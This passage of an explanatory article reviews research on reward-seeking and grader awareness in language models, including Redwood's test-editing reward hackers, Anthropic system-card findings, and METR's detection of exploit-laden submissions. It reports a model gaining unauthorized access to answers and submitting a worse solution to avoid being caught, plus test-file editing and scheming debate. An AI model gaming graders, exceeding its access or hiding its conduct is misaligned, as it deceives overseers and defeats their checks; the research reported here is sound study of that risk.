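These figures are for list comprehensions on short tasks, averaged over the three opponents. Redwood separately had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly, which matches the difference between the two rows. The comparison is a little unfair to Kimi K2.5, though, because the documents described OpenAI's graders and leadership.

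The gpt-oss-120b result is some of the best evidence that cheating on tests can generalize. Redwood's training rewarded passing tests, and the invented documents never mentioned editing test files. Learning only to edit tests would not explain a change in how the model builds lists.

A low score on this measure is harder to interpret than a high one. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their training recipe many times before the models reliably acted on the documents, so a low score for a new model could mean either that it doesn't care about its grader or that the documents didn't work. More capable models might also notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

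### Signs in newer models

Nobody has published a grader gap for the strongest models of 2026, but their developers have found related behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the tests the company ran before releasing the model in May, describes the model's tendency to reason about how its outputs will be graded. Anthropic found only modest effects on behaviour but considers the trend worth watching.

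According to Højmark and colleagues, early snapshots of Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit. Anthropic also monitored a model's internal activations and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt said nothing about grading and the model never mentioned it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5's activations distinguish environments that are easy to exploit from those that aren't. Both this distinction and unspoken reasoning about graders became stronger over training. When Anthropic's researchers altered the activations to counteract the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

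The Fable 5 result shows that a recent frontier model uses its representation of the grader, but not for what purpose. A model whose goal is to do its task well might also use that representation to work out what the task requires, and would then score worse without it. Højmark and colleagues describe both findings as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

An incident with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, complicates the idea that such models act only to get a high score. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It gave up some of its score to avoid being caught. Its behaviour still depended on beliefs about oversight, but those beliefs concerned whoever might examine the result.

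Højmark and colleagues also cite METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

### Which results survive the sceptical readings

Turner warned that a model might mention reward because it is repeating its training text or using the word loosely, and that most reward hacking is plain specification gaming. Each explanation accounts for part of the evidence.

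Imitation may explain why models talk about reward, but not why they did so much more often during reinforcement learning. Training may have strengthened a habit that began as imitation, but such a habit can still guide behaviour.

Loose wording is a bigger problem for the transcripts, but it doesn't affect the grader gap, which doesn't depend on the model's words. If the model used "the grader" just to mean whoever it is supposed to satisfy, the late checkpoint should not have sided with the grader against both users and OpenAI's leadership.

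Specification gaming can explain why a model edits tests or hard-codes answers, since the model may have learned a trick that works. But it can't explain changes in the model's use of quotation marks and list comprehensions, which don't help pass any test.

The grader gap, its growth and the honesty results therefore hold under all three readings, but the raw counts of how often models mention graders don't, at least as evidence of motive. In the number test, the user's instruction was clear but the prompt may have looked like a game, so its result is stronger evidence than the counts and weaker than the other findings.

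The surviving results establish reward-seeking in Højmark and colleagues' sense, which leaves open whether the model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. In the discussion of the toy environment, one of the researchers wrote that the right conclusion about the late checkpoint is "we can't tell what it is". A commenter objected that a schemer wouldn't expose itself by following such a trivial hint, so the model probably wanted reward for its own sake. The researcher replied that a schemer might correctly judge that nobody would retrain it over an odd number. The researcher added that it might also have developed a strong habit of seeking reward, because doing so worked so well in training that it rarely needed to think about its long-term goal.

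These results also do not meet Turner's conditions for a reward optimizer, which are that the system reliably chooses reward over the task, learned to do so in ordinary training, and tries to influence the reward signal itself.

| Result | Takes reward over the task | Ordinary training | Influences the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's curriculum | In about 1 trial in 700 | No, it rewarded gaming at every stage | Yes, in those trials |
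| o3 and the promise | No, breaking the promise finished the task | Yes, apart from the added documents | No |
| o3 and the number | Sometimes, on one simple request | Yes | No |
| Redwood's reward hackers | Pass the tests without solving the problem | Reinforcement learning with tests the model could edit | Arguably, by editing the test files |

Redwood's models come closest, because they changed test files, which are part of the mechanism that computes the reward, without being shown how. Turner could answer that they did this only on coding problems, and that they may want the tests to pass without caring about the reward that follows. To find out, someone would have to give the models a way to raise the recorded reward while the tests still failed. Højmark and colleagues didn't include that choice in their experiments, and Redwood had not yet published its own account of the models when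 Højmark and colleagues' paper appeared.
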